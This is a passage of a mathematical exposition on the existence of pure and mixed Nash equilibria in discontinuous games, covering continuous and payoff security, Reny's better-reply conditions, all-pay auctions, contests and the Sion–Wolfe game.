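Barelli and Soza (2012), in *A note on the equilibrium existence problem in discontinuous games*, let the securing strategy vary with the others' choices. Barelli and Meneghel published the condition under the same title in 2013. Player i can **continuously secure** the payoff a at x if there is a correspondence bᵢ, defined on a neighbourhood of x₋ᵢ, that has nonempty convex values and a closed graph and satisfies

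uᵢ(yᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ a for every z₋ᵢ in the neighbourhood and every yᵢ in bᵢ(z₋ᵢ).

A game with quasiconcave payoffs is **continuously secure** if it meets the definition of multiple security with "continuously secure" in place of "multiply secure". In the matching game, player 1 continuously secures 1 with the reply b₁(x₂) = {x₂}. Any profile with x₁ ≠ x₂ has a neighbourhood in which x₁ and x₂ never coincide, so player 1 gets 0 throughout it. If x₁ = x₂ ≠ 1/2, player 2 can secure more by moving to 1/2. The game is therefore continuously secure.

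Multiple security implies continuous security. Let bᵢ(z₋ᵢ) be the set of all weighted averages of the strategies ŷᵢᵏ whose sets Fᵏ contain z₋ᵢ. Each of these strategies yields at least a against z₋ᵢ, so by quasiconcavity their weighted averages do too.

The existence proof again changes in only one place. Player i could previously use the strategy ŷᵢᵏ at z, but can now use any strategy in bᵢᵏ(z₋ᵢ). The weighted averages of these strategies still form a correspondence with nonempty convex values and a closed graph, so the rest of the argument still holds. The strategies may now come from an infinite-dimensional set, and the proof then uses the Glicksberg–Fan theorem instead of Kakutani's.

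The requirement that bᵢ have convex values corrects a gap that Reny found in Barelli and Meneghel's proof, which does not assume convex values but treats certain convex hulls as compact. The gap is harmless in a Euclidean space, where the convex hull of a compact set is compact. In infinite dimensions, the hull may not even be closed. For example, in the space of square-summable sequences, let eₙ be the sequence with 1 in position n and 0 elsewhere. The points eₙ/n together with 0 form a compact set. The sum of the terms 2⁻ⁿeₙ/n is a limit of weighted averages of these points, but it is not a weighted average of finitely many of them, because it has infinitely many nonzero coordinates. Reny also repairs the proof under a weaker assumption, that the convex hulls of the sets bᵢ(z₋ᵢ) form a correspondence with a closed graph.

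### Dasgupta and Maskin's pure-strategy theorem

Dasgupta and Maskin's older theorem also covers the matching game. It is the same as the theorem for continuous quasiconcave payoffs, except that instead of continuity it requires every payoff uᵢ to be upper semicontinuous and every value function vᵢ to be lower semicontinuous.

In the matching game, player 1's payoff is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. It is upper semicontinuous because the diagonal is closed. The value functions are the constants v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0. The best-reply map sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 1/2), and its only fixed point is the equilibrium.

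Dasgupta and Maskin also used graph continuity, a stronger condition than lower semicontinuity of vᵢ. It requires that, from any profile, player i can adjust xᵢ as the others move so that player i's payoff changes continuously at that profile. In the matching game, player 1 can do this by copying x₂ if the points initially coincide and keeping x₁ fixed if they differ.

The theorem's conditions imply continuous security. If x is not an equilibrium, some player i has uᵢ(x) < vᵢ(x₋ᵢ). For any number c strictly between these two values, upper semicontinuity keeps uᵢ below c and lower semicontinuity keeps vᵢ above c at profiles close enough to x, so player i's best replies continuously secure c.

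Continuous security also covers games in which best replies do not exist. Suppose an observer joins the two sellers of the pricing game, names a number x₃ in [0, 1], and receives 1 if x₃ equals seller 1's price. The only equilibrium is (0, 0, 0). Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem does not apply, because the sellers' payoffs are not upper semicontinuous. Multiple security fails at (0, 0, x₃) with x₃ > 0, where the sellers cannot improve and the observer cannot cover all nearby prices with finitely many guesses. But the game is continuously secure, because the observer can copy seller 1's price if x₃ differs from it, and otherwise, as before, a seller can secure more.

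### Conditions that depend only on rankings

The targets aᵢ are payoff numbers, so multiple and continuous security can fail after a change of numbers that leaves every player's ranking unchanged. The ordinal condition introduced with the pricing game avoids this by requiring that, for every y in a neighbourhood U of a profile that is not an equilibrium, some player i's strategy ŷᵢ satisfies

uᵢ(ŷᵢ, z₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(y) for every z in U.

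Reny published an existence theorem based on this condition in 2016, and his later survey calls it the **secure better-reply property**. Better-reply security implies it, since a player who secures aᵢ gets more than at any profile where uᵢ(y) < aᵢ. The existence proof must choose between strategies where neighbourhoods overlap, and since there are no targets to compare, Reny compares worst cases. Player i prefers the strategy for one neighbourhood to the strategy for another if every outcome of the first is at least as good for i as some outcome of the second, when the others' strategies range over the corresponding neighbourhood.

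Reny also shows that a player need not be checked if that player's best replies exist, form convex sets and have a closed graph. It is then enough to check the remaining players at profiles where this player is already choosing a best reply. In the pricing game with an observer, that leaves only profiles with x₃ = p₁, where the sellers' price cuts work as before. The same paper gives an ordinal version of continuous security and derives it from this result using a game in which players choose reply rules instead of strategies.

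All the conditions so far can fail because of payoff jumps that don't affect incentives. Suppose player 1 receives x₁, plus a bonus of 2 if x₂ > 1/2, and player 2 always receives 0. Player 1 should always choose 1. Near (0, 1/2), however, player 1 gets at least 2 when x₂ > 1/2 but can secure at most 1, because a small change in x₂ can remove the bonus.

This game can be handled with a **local better reply**, a strategy ŷᵢ of one player i such that uᵢ(ŷᵢ, z₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(z) for every z near x. Both sides of the inequality use the same z₋ᵢ, so the bonus cancels. *Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Nessah and Tian, 2014) studies conditions of this type under the name transfer continuity. Local better replies do not cover the pricing game, because near (0.4, 0.4) which seller gains from a given price cut depends on whose price is lower.

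Reny's survey combines the two ideas. The strategies ŷᵢ form a **robust better reply** at x if there is a neighbourhood U of x such that, for every y in U, some player i has

uᵢ(ŷᵢ, z₋ᵢ) > min(uᵢ(z), uᵢ(y)) for every z in U.

Secure and local better replies both satisfy this inequality. The most general version in the survey replaces ŷᵢ with a correspondence bᵢ(z) that has nonempty convex values and a closed graph. In games with compact convex strategy sets and bounded quasiconcave payoffs, each condition in the table guarantees a pure equilibrium if it holds at every profile that is not an equilibrium.

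| Condition | Pricing | Rough matching | Exact matching | Pricing with observer | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Maskin | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Better-reply security | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Multiple security | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Continuous security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secure better replies | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Local better replies | No | No | No | No | Yes |
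| Local better replies, with correspondences | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robust better replies | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Robust better replies, with correspondences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Better-reply security implies multiple security, which implies continuous security. Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions imply both continuous security and local better replies with correspondences. Every condition in the table implies the last one.

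Even the last condition can fail because of an irrelevant bonus. Suppose seller 1 in the pricing game also receives 1 whenever seller 2 charges more than 0.4. Take a profile y near (0.4, 0.4) in which both prices exceed 0.4 and seller 2's is lower. At y, seller 1 gets 1 and seller 2 gets more than 0.24. Now suppose one seller charges 0.4 and the other charges a slightly lower price p. The cheaper seller earns less than at y, so the inequality requires a reply that improves on p, which must lie strictly between p and 0.4. As p rises to 0.4, these replies converge to 0.4. Because the graph is closed, 0.4 must also be a reply at (0.4, 0.4), where it does not raise the seller's payoff.

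Reny's remedy lets us check the condition with another bounded function in place of uᵢ, as long as it is quasiconcave in player i's own strategy. Equilibrium is still defined by the original payoffs. Here, leaving out the bonus is enough. More generally, it makes sense to check the conditions after removing from each player's payoff any term that the player cannot influence.

### Payoffs that are not quasiconcave

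In 1981 Kazuo Nishimura and James Friedman proved that a game with continuous payoffs and compact convex strategy sets in Euclidean spaces can have a pure equilibrium without quasiconcavity. They assumed that at every profile x that is not an equilibrium, there is a player i and a coordinate of xᵢ such that i's best replies all raise that coordinate or all lower it. For strategies in [0, 1], this means that i's best replies are all greater than xᵢ or all less.

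For example, suppose player 1 receives (x₁ − x₂)², as in the pursuit game, but player 2 receives −(x₂ − 1/4)². Player 1's payoff is still not quasiconcave, but Nishimura and Friedman's condition holds, because player 2's only best reply is always 1/4, and player 1's only best reply to 1/4 is 1. The equilibrium is (1, 1/4). In the pursuit game, the condition fails at (1/2, 1/2), because player 2 is already playing a best reply and player 1's two best replies lie on opposite sides of 1/2.

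McLennan and colleagues bring such games into the theory of discontinuous payoffs. The earlier proofs use quasiconcavity only at the end, to show that an average of strategies yielding at least aᵢ also yields at least aᵢ. The authors avoid this step by replacing the requirement uᵢ(z) < aᵢ with

zᵢ is not in the convex hull of {wᵢ : uᵢ(wᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ aᵢ}.

At the fixed point, every zᵢ is an average of strategies in this set, which contradicts the new requirement. When payoffs are quasiconcave, the set is convex, so the two requirements are the same.

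Nishimura and Friedman's theorem follows from this version. Their condition implies that xᵢ lies outside the convex hull of player i's best replies to x₋ᵢ. Because payoffs are continuous, one of these best replies secures vᵢ(x₋ᵢ) − ε for any ε > 0. If ε is small, every strategy that yields at least that payoff against nearby z₋ᵢ is close to a best reply to x₋ᵢ, so the convex hull of these strategies contains no zᵢ near xᵢ.

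The same device works with continuous security. In an example by Barelli and Soza, two firms choose product qualities in [0, 1], and firm 1 receives 1 if it matches firm 2 and 0 otherwise. In one version, firm 2 receives 1 for quality 1. For qualities 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, it receives 1, 2 and 3 respectively if firm 1's quality is more than 0.1 lower. Otherwise it receives 0. Firm 2's payoff is not quasiconcave, because these profitable qualities are isolated points. When the firms' qualities differ, firm 1 can copy firm 2. When both equal some q < 1, firm 2 can secure 1 by choosing quality 1, and every choice that earns it at least 1 is higher than q. The convex hull of those choices therefore excludes q and all qualities close to it. The only equilibrium is (1, 1).

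This device does not cover the quantity game with a fixed cost of 0.16, even though that game has pure equilibria. At (0.2, 0.2) both firms make a loss, and the condition fails because each firm's best replies are 0 and 0.4, whose convex hull contains 0.2. McLennan and colleagues deal with such cases by letting the analyst ignore some of a player's options. Suppose we allow firm 2 only to stay out. At any profile with q₂ > 0, firm 2's only permitted reply differs from q₂. At (q₁, 0) with q₁ ≠ 1/2, firm 1 can secure almost 0.09, and only quantities near 1/2 earn that much. This leaves (1/2, 0), where we still have to check that firm 2 does not want to enter.

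McLennan and colleagues use restrictions of this kind to obtain a condition that holds exactly when an equilibrium exists. It is almost trivial that existence implies the condition, because each player can be restricted to their equilibrium strategy. They therefore regard the theorem as useful only when someone can find suitable restrictions without already knowing an equilibrium.

Reny's survey uses the same convex hulls to extend robust better replies to these games. In *A Weakening of Reny's Robust Better-Reply Correspondence Property*, Crettez, Nessah and Tazdaït (2025) prove that a pure equilibrium exists under an even weaker condition in games with compact convex strategy sets and payoffs that need not be quasiconcave. Their results strictly generalise those of Reny's survey and the theorems based on better-reply, multiple and continuous security.

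### Why better replies must be robust

A simpler condition would require each non-equilibrium profile to have a neighbourhood U and one strategy ŷᵢ for each player such that, at every z in U, some player i gains by switching to ŷᵢ. The gain would not have to persist when the other players' strategies change. Reny gives a three-player game that meets this condition and has no pure equilibrium.

The players choose a, b and c in [0, 1]. Each player's payoff is either their own number or 1 minus it, so each wants to choose 1 or 0, depending on what the others do.

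| | b ≤ 1/3 | 1/3 < b < 2/3 | b ≥ 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 wants a to be | 0 | 1 if c ≤ 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 wants b to be | 1 if c ≤ 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1 if c ≤ 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1 if c ≤ 1/2, otherwise 0 |
| Player 3 wants c to be | 0 | 0 if a ≤ 1/2, otherwise 1 | 1 |

In an equilibrium, b would have to be 0 or 1. If b = 1, player 3 chooses 1, and player 2 then prefers 0. If b = 0, player 3 chooses 0, and player 2 then prefers 1. So there is no equilibrium, even though the strategy sets are compact and convex and each player's payoff is linear in that player's own number.

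Wherever b < 2/3, at least one player gains by switching to their strategy in (0, 1, 0). If c ≤ 1/2, player 2 gains by choosing 1. If c > 1/2 and b ≤ 1/3, player 3 gains by choosing 0. If c > 1/2 and b is between 1/3 and 2/3, player 1 gains by choosing 0, unless a is 0, in which case player 3 gains by choosing 0. By a similar argument, the same holds for (1, 0, 1) wherever b > 1/3. The two regions are open and together cover every profile.

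At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), each player gets 1/2 and could get 1 by switching. But no player can secure more than 1/2, because a small change in another player's number can reverse which end a player prefers.

Prokopovych proved in 2013 that the simpler condition is enough when two players each choose from [0, 1]. In *Better response dynamics and Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games*, Kukushkin proves existence under conditions weaker than better-reply security for some other classes of games. These include potential games, in which a single function rises whenever any player makes an improvement, and games with strategic complements, in which a higher choice by one player makes the others want to choose higher too. In these games, finitely many individual improvements can also bring the players close to the set of equilibria.

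## The all-pay auction and mixed equilibria

Two bidders compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses a bid in [0, 1], and both pay their bids, win or lose. The higher bid wins the prize, and a tie gives each bidder half of it. Bidder i therefore earns

- 1 − bᵢ if bᵢ > bⱼ,
- 1/2 − bᵢ if bᵢ = bⱼ,
- −bᵢ if bᵢ < bⱼ.

Economists use this auction as a model of lobbying, lawsuits and research races, where the losers do not get their spending back.

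The auction has no pure equilibrium. Bidder i can get arbitrarily close to 1 − bⱼ by bidding slightly more than bⱼ, and if bⱼ = 1, bidding 0 earns exactly that amount. The value functions therefore add up to 2 − b₁ − b₂, while the payoffs add up to 1 − b₁ − b₂. At every pure profile the two bidders' possible gains from deviating add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, and there is no pure ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/2. At (0.4, 0.4), for example, each bidder earns 0.1 and could get almost 0.6.

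Reny's theorem for pure strategies does not apply because the payoffs are not quasiconcave. Against a bid of 0.5, a bidder earns at least 0 by bidding either 0 or any amount from 0.5 up, and these bids do not form a convex set.

### Uniform bidding

Suppose bidder 2 draws a bid uniformly from [0, 1]. A bid of b in this range then wins with probability b and costs b, so it earns bidder 1 an expected payoff of 0. By symmetry, it is an equilibrium for both to bid uniformly. Each pays 1/2 on average, so their combined payments equal the value of the prize on average.

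There is no other equilibrium. Adding bⱼ − 1/2 to bidder i's payoff leaves i's incentives unchanged, because i does not control bⱼ, and it makes the game zero-sum with value 0. In any equilibrium, bidder 1's strategy must then guarantee at least 0 in the adjusted game. If this strategy has mean m, then for every bid y of bidder 2,

P(b₁ > y) + P(b₁ = y)/2 − 1/2 − m + y ≥ 0.

The average of P(b₁ > y) over all y in [0, 1] is m, so the left side averages to 0. Since the left side is never negative, it equals 0 for almost every y, which gives P(b₁ > y) = 1/2 + m − y. The right side of this equation lies between 0 and 1 for y near 0 only if m ≤ 1/2, and for y near 1 only if m ≥ 1/2. So m = 1/2 and P(b₁ > y) = 1 − y, which means b₁ is uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. The same argument applies to bidder 2.

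### Existence without a formula

Checking that uniform bidding is an equilibrium takes one line, but finding an equilibrium is harder when there are several prizes or the bidders differ. An existence theorem can establish that an equilibrium exists before anyone has found one.

As in the pursuit game, mixed strategies make each player's payoff quasiconcave in their own strategy, but the payoffs still jump. If bidder 1 bids 0.4 + 1/k against 0.4, bidder 1's payoff converges to 0.6 as k grows, but the payoff at the limit is 0.1, so Glicksberg's theorem does not apply. Reny's theorem applies if the mixed extension is better-reply secure, which holds if it is payoff secure and reciprocally upper semicontinuous. The latter condition means that one player's payoff jumps down at a limit only if another's jumps up.

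Reciprocal upper semicontinuity is usually the easier condition to check. If the sum of the payoffs is upper semicontinuous at pure profiles, the expected sum is upper semicontinuous at mixed profiles, and the condition follows. In the auction, the expected sum is 1 − E[b₁] − E[b₂], which is continuous.

A game can satisfy reciprocal upper semicontinuity at every pure profile and still violate it in mixed strategies. Suppose two players choose numbers in [0, 1] and receive payoffs (−2, 1) at (1, 1), (1, −2) at (0, 0), and 0 each everywhere else. At each of these two points, one payoff jumps down and the other jumps up. If both players mix equally on 0 and 1, each has an expected payoff of −1/4. If player 1 instead mixes equally on 1/k and 1 − 1/k, with k > 1, while player 2's strategy stays the same, both expected payoffs are 0. As k grows, player 1's strategy converges to the equal mixture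 of 0 and 1, and both payoffs drop from 0 to −1/4 in the limit.

### Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem

Dasgupta and Maskin (1982), in *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games, 1*, which a journal published in 1986, approached the problem through finite grids. Their theorem gives conditions under which every limit of grid equilibria, as the grids become finer, is a mixed equilibrium of the original game. The strategy sets are compact and convex, and the payoffs are bounded and satisfy three assumptions:

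- **Diagonal jumps.** Payoffs jump only where the players' strategies satisfy one of finitely many one-to-one relations, such as b₁ = b₂.
- **Weak lower semicontinuity.** For each strategy xᵢ in an interval, there are fixed weights such that the weighted average of player i's limiting payoffs just below and just above xᵢ is at least the payoff at xᵢ, whichever of the others' strategies cause a jump there.
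- **Upper semicontinuous sum.** The sum of the payoffs is upper semicontinuous.

In the auction, a tie at b < 1 earns 1/2 − b, which is the average of the limiting payoffs from bidding just below b (−b) and just above it (1 − b). A tie at 1 earns −1/2, but bidders cannot bid higher, and a slightly lower bid earns about −1, so weak lower semicontinuity fails at this one profile. The proof needs only a small adjustment because a bid of 0 always does at least as well as a bid of 1.

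Let σᵏ be equilibria on finer and finer grids. Some subsequence converges weak* to a profile σ, and the bidders' expected payoffs along it converge to numbers α₁ and α₂.

Suppose σⱼ chooses the bid y with probability zero. Ties at y then have probability zero in the limit, so the payoffs of nearby grid bids against σⱼᵏ converge to uᵢ(y, σⱼ). No grid bid gives bidder i more than i's payoff in the grid equilibrium, so uᵢ(y, σⱼ) ≤ αᵢ. This covers all but countably many bids, because a distribution can give positive probability to only countably many points. The argument depends on payoffs jumping only on the diagonal, so that for each y there is a jump at only one rival bid.

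The remaining bids are those that σⱼ chooses with positive probability. Suppose y < 1 is such a bid. Bids slightly above y earn at least almost as much as y, and the previous step proves the inequality for some of them, so uᵢ(y, σⱼ) ≤ αᵢ. The inequality also holds for y = 1, because a bid of 1 earns at most 0 and bids close to 0 lose almost nothing. In other games, weak lower semicontinuity guarantees that suitable nearby strategies exist.

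At the limit σ, no bid earns bidder i more than αᵢ, so averaging over i's own bids gives uᵢ(σ) ≤ αᵢ. The sum of the expected payoffs is upper semicontinuous, so u₁(σ) + u₂(σ) ≥ α₁ + α₂. Together, these inequalities give uᵢ(σ) = αᵢ for each bidder. Neither bidder can therefore gain by changing bids, so σ is an equilibrium.

If bids must be multiples of 0.01, one equilibrium has both bidders choose each of 0, 0.01, …, 0.99 with probability 1/100. A bid of b wins outright with probability b and ties with probability 0.01, so its expected payoff is 0.005. In another equilibrium, they choose only the odd multiples 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, each with probability 1/50, and their expected payoff is 0. As the grid becomes finer, both equilibria converge to uniform bidding.

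The pursuit game in which player 1 receives nothing at the ends of the interval violates only the assumption about diagonal jumps. Player 1's payoff drops at 0 and 1 against every y, and in the limit player 1 chooses only these two points. The first step therefore fails for every strategy of player 2.

Reny also derives the theorem from better-reply security. Diagonal jumps and weak lower semicontinuity together make the mixed extension payoff secure, because a player can replace each strategy with a random one close to it. In the auction, a bidder can replace a bid of 0.4 with a uniform draw from [0.4, 0.41]. The expected payoff then varies continuously with the rival's bid, so a small change in the rival's distribution changes it only slightly.

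### Payoff security in pure and mixed strategies

The auction is payoff secure in pure strategies, since a slightly higher bid secures almost any payoff. But payoff security in pure strategies does not, in general, make the mixed extension payoff secure. *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona 2003, published in 2005) gives a counterexample using a zero-sum game by Sion and Wolfe. Players 1 and 2 choose x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1]. Player 2 wins one unit if x₂ lies strictly between x₁ and x₁ + 1/2. Neither wins if x₂ equals x₁ or x₁ + 1/2, and player 1 wins one unit otherwise.

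Carmona checks that the game is payoff secure and then shows by contradiction that its mixed extension is not. The game is zero-sum, so its mixed extension is reciprocally upper semicontinuous. If the mixed extension were also payoff secure, it would have an equilibrium, but Sion and Wolfe had proved that it has none.

To see what goes wrong, suppose player 1 chooses 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, and player 2 chooses 1. Player 2 draws in both cases, so her expected payoff is 0. Now suppose player 1 replaces 1/2 with 1/2 − η for a small η > 0. If player 2 still chooses 1, she loses to this number and her expected payoff is −1/3. If she chooses a number strictly between 1/2 − η and 1 − η, she wins with probability 1/3 and loses with probability 2/3, which also gives −1/3. Every other choice does worse. Player 2 therefore gets 0 at the original profile but cannot secure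 more than −1/3.

Player 2 has a securing strategy against either of player 1's numbers alone. Choosing 3/4 wins against every x₁ near 1/2, and choosing 1 never loses to an x₁ near 1. But 3/4 loses to 1, and 1 loses to numbers just below 1/2. At a pure profile, player 2 can choose a securing strategy for the particular x₁, but against a mixture the same strategy has to work for all the numbers player 1 might choose.

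Conversely, Reny notes that the mixed extension can be payoff secure when the original game is not, because players can use mixed strategies to secure payoffs that they cannot secure with pure strategies.

### Uniform payoff security

Monteiro and Page (2007), in *Uniform payoff security and Nash equilibrium in compact games*, strengthen the condition on pure strategies so that it does carry over. A game is **uniformly payoff secure** if, for every player i, every strategy xᵢ and every ε > 0, there is one strategy x̂ᵢ such that, for every y₋ᵢ,

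uᵢ(x̂ᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, y₋ᵢ) − ε for every z₋ᵢ close enough to y₋ᵢ.

Payoff security allows x̂ᵢ to depend on y₋ᵢ, but here the same x̂ᵢ must work against all of them.

In the auction, a player can replace a bid b < 1 with b + η, where η is at most ε and small enough that b + η ≤ 1. If the rival bids y ≤ b, the new bid beats every bid near y and earns 1 − b − η, which is at least the original payoff minus η. If y > b, the original bid earns −b and the new bid earns at least −b − η. A bid of 1 has no higher bid to replace it, but it never earns more than 0, so a bid of 0 can replace it. A bid of 0 can also replace any other bid within ε of 1, since such a bid earns at most ε.

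**Theorem.** Suppose a game has finitely many players, compact strategy sets, bounded measurable payoffs and an upper semicontinuous sum of payoffs. If it is uniformly payoff secure, it has a mixed equilibrium.

To see why the mixed extension is payoff secure, take a mixed profile σ. Some pure strategy xᵢ earns at least uᵢ(σ) against σ₋ᵢ. Let x̂ᵢ be the replacement for xᵢ, and let f(y₋ᵢ) be the lowest payoff that x̂ᵢ yields at y₋ᵢ or in the limit as the others' strategies approach y₋ᵢ. Then f is lower semicontinuous and at least uᵢ(xᵢ, y₋ᵢ) − ε everywhere. Because f is also bounded, its expectation cannot jump down when the distribution changes slightly. So x̂ᵢ earns at least uᵢ(σ) − 2ε against all mixed strategies close enough to σ₋ᵢ.

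A single check on pure bids shows that the auction has a mixed equilibrium. Monteiro and Page state their theorem slightly more generally, requiring only that the mixed extension be reciprocally upper semicontinuous.

Whether payoff security and reciprocal upper semicontinuity both hold can depend on how ties are broken. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg (2018), in *Efficiency and Equilibria in Games of Optimal Derivative Design*, study firms that sell financial contracts to customers who are sometimes indifferent between them. With an efficient rule for assigning these customers, the game between profit-maximising firms meets both conditions. They point out that if each firm expects to lose every tie, payoff security holds but reciprocal upper semicontinuity fails. The same happens in the auction if nobody gets the prize after a tie. A bidder can still secure the payoff by bidding slightly more,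 but if bidder 2 bids 0.4 and bidder 1's bid falls to 0.4, bidder 1's payoff drops from almost 0.6 to −0.4 while bidder 2's stays at −0.4. Uniform bidding is still an equilibrium, because ties then have probability zero.

### The finite better-reply property

Reny gives a more general condition for the existence of an equilibrium, and the proof needs only Nash's theorem for finite games. A game has the **finite better-reply property** if, for every mixed profile m that is not an equilibrium, there are a neighbourhood U of m and a finite set Fᵢ of mixed strategies for each player i such that, at every profile in U, some player i gains by switching to a strategy in Fᵢ.

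In the auction, for example, the bidders' payoffs near (0.4, 0.4) add up to about 0.2, so at least one bidder expects about 0.1 or less. That bidder can get about 0.59 by bidding 0.41, so F₁ = F₂ = {0.41} is enough near this point.

**Theorem.** A game with finitely many players, compact strategy sets and bounded measurable payoffs has a mixed equilibrium if it has the finite better-reply property.

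*Proof.* Suppose there is no equilibrium. Then every mixed profile has such a neighbourhood. The set of mixed profiles is compact, so finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. For each player i, combine the sets Fᵢ from this finite cover into one finite set. At every mixed profile, some player gains by switching to a strategy in that player's combined set.

Now consider the finite game in which each player must choose from the combined set. By Nash's theorem, it has a mixed equilibrium. A mixture of finitely many mixed strategies is itself a mixed strategy, so this equilibrium is a mixed profile of the original game. No player can gain there by switching to a strategy in the combined set, which is a contradiction. ∎

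The gains need not persist when the other players' strategies change. A similar condition on pure strategies was not enough in the three-player game with no pure equilibrium, where each payoff was linear in the player's own number but not in the others'. Expected payoffs, however, are linear in every player's mixed strategy, so averaging the payoffs in the finite game gives the payoffs in the original game.

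Baye, Tian and Zhou had used a stronger condition in 1993. For each m that is not an equilibrium, they required one mixed profile m̂ such that, for every m′ near m,

Σ uᵢ(m̂ᵢ, m′₋ᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(m′).

If the sum on the left is larger, at least one player gains by switching to m̂ᵢ, so the finite better-reply property holds with one strategy per player. Like Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption about the sum, this condition depends on the payoff units, but the finite better-reply property does not.

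Both conditions require checking neighbourhoods of mixed profiles. Prokopovych and Yannelis found a condition on pure strategies in 2014 that implies the one by Baye, Tian and Zhou. A game is **uniformly diagonally secure** if, for every profile x and every ε > 0, there is a profile x̂ such that, for every profile y and every z close enough to y,

Σ [uᵢ(x̂ᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)] > Σ [uᵢ(xᵢ, y₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(y)] − ε.

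Each side is the sum of the players' gains from switching one at a time. Uniform payoff security and an upper semicontinuous sum of payoffs together imply this inequality, so the auction satisfies it. The inequality also allows some payoff jumps that Monteiro and Page's theorem excludes. Suppose bidder 1 receives an extra 1 whenever bidder 2 bids more than 1/2. The sum of payoffs is then no longer upper semicontinuous, but the bonus cancels from every gain, so the auction is still uniformly diagonally secure.

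### Contests with several prizes

*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) studies a contest among n people, each of whom produces work of quality q at a cost of q^β, where β > 0. The contestant ranked kth by quality receives a prize pₖ. Higher ranks never receive less than lower ones, and ties are broken at random. With two contestants, one prize and β = 1, this is the all-pay auction. Unless all the prizes are equal, the contest has no pure equilibrium and exactly one symmetric mixed equilibrium.

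Golrezaei and colleagues prove existence with a version of better-reply security for symmetric games that covers only profiles in which everyone uses the same distribution μ. If such a profile is not an equilibrium, a contestant must be able to secure more than its payoff there, even if its rivals all switch to any one distribution near μ. The payoff at these profiles must also be upper semicontinuous in μ, which holds because it equals 1/n minus the expected cost, and the expected cost is continuous.

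The proof of the security condition starts with a quality that would earn more than μ does. If μ gives that quality positive probability, the proof uses a nearby quality that has probability zero instead. A small change in the rivals' distribution then has little effect on the chance of beating them. For example, suppose both bidders in the auction choose 0 or 0.4 with probability 1/2 each, so each has an expected payoff of 0.3. Bidding 0.4 for certain would earn 0.35, but only 0.1 if the rival replaced 0.4 with a slightly higher bid. Bidding 0.41 would earn 0.59, even if the rival's bids rose by less than 0.01.

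The equilibrium also has an explicit form. Let h(t) be the expected prize of a contestant who beats each rival independently with probability t. If the last prize is zero, each contestant draws t uniformly from [0, 1] and produces quality h(t)^(1/β). With three contestants, one prize and linear costs, this quality is t². A contestant who produces q then beats each rival with probability √q and wins with probability q, so the expected prize equals the cost. The formula proves existence directly in this model, but unlike the security argument, this proof requires finding a candidate equilibrium first.

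### A procurement rule with a moving target

*The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (Riane, 2026) analyses a rule that Morocco introduced in 2023 for public contracts. The authority estimates a cost E and calculates the reference price P = (E + x̄)/2, where x̄ is the average bid. The highest bid that does not exceed P wins. If every bid exceeds P, the lowest wins. A lottery breaks ties. In the model, firms care only about winning, so their payoffs always sum to 1.

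The game has no pure equilibrium, and Riane shows that it is neither uniformly payoff secure nor uniformly diagonally secure. For example, with three firms and E = 100, a bid of 90 wins against rivals who both bid 75, because P is then exactly 90. Slightly lower bids also win, but slightly higher ones exceed P and lose. Against rivals who bid 90 and 75, a bid of 90 ties, slightly higher bids win, and slightly lower ones lose. No single replacement for 90 works in both cases, and keeping 90 is not safe either, since the tied rival could bid slightly more.

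Riane therefore adapts Dasgupta and Maskin's proof. With three or more firms, P depends on everyone's bid, so the jumps no longer follow one-to-one relations between two bids. But a given bid z equals P only when the rivals' bids have one particular sum. Different values of z require different sums, so at most countably many of these sums can have positive probability, and the first step of the proof still works.

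The next step has a gap. Weak lower semicontinuity requires a single pair of weights, one for slightly lower bids and one for slightly higher bids, that works against all rival bids that cause a jump. For a bid of 90, all the weight must be on lower bids if the rivals bid 75 and 75, but at least half must be on higher bids if they bid 90 and 75. Riane checks these cases separately, so the proof does not establish existence for three or more firms. Showing that the limits of the grid equilibria give no single bid positive probability would complete the proof, because this step would then be unnecessary.

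Riane finds explicit equilibria for two firms. If E = 100 and the lowest permitted bid is 10, then in one equilibrium each firm bids uniformly between 10 and 70 half the time and uniformly between 70 and 90 the other half. Any bid from 10 to 90 then wins with probability 1/2, and no other bid does better.

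## The Sion–Wolfe game and responses to non-existence

Carmona's counterexample on payoff security used a zero-sum game that Sion and Wolfe published in 1957. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both in [0, 1], and player 1 receives from player 2

- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,
- 1 otherwise.

Sion and Wolfe interpreted the game as a contest over two battlefields. Each player divides one unit of force between them, with player 1 sending x to the first and player 2 sending y. Player 2 also has half a unit stationed permanently at the second. Player 2 wins both battlefields if x < y < x + 1/2. Otherwise, apart from ties, each player wins one, which counts as a success for player 1.

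### The gap between 1/3 and 3/7

Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3.

| Player 2's choice | y = 0 | 0 < y < 1/2 | y = 1/2 | 1/2 < y < 1 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 expects | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

No mixed strategy guarantees player 1 more than 1/3. Let p be the probability that player 1's number x is below 1/2. If p ≤ 1/3, player 2 can choose y = 1, which loses only to numbers below 1/2, so player 1 expects at most p. If p > 1/3, the probability that x < y exceeds 1/3 for some y < 1/2, because it rises to p as y rises to 1/2. Player 2 can choose this y, which beats every smaller x, so player 1 expects less than 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

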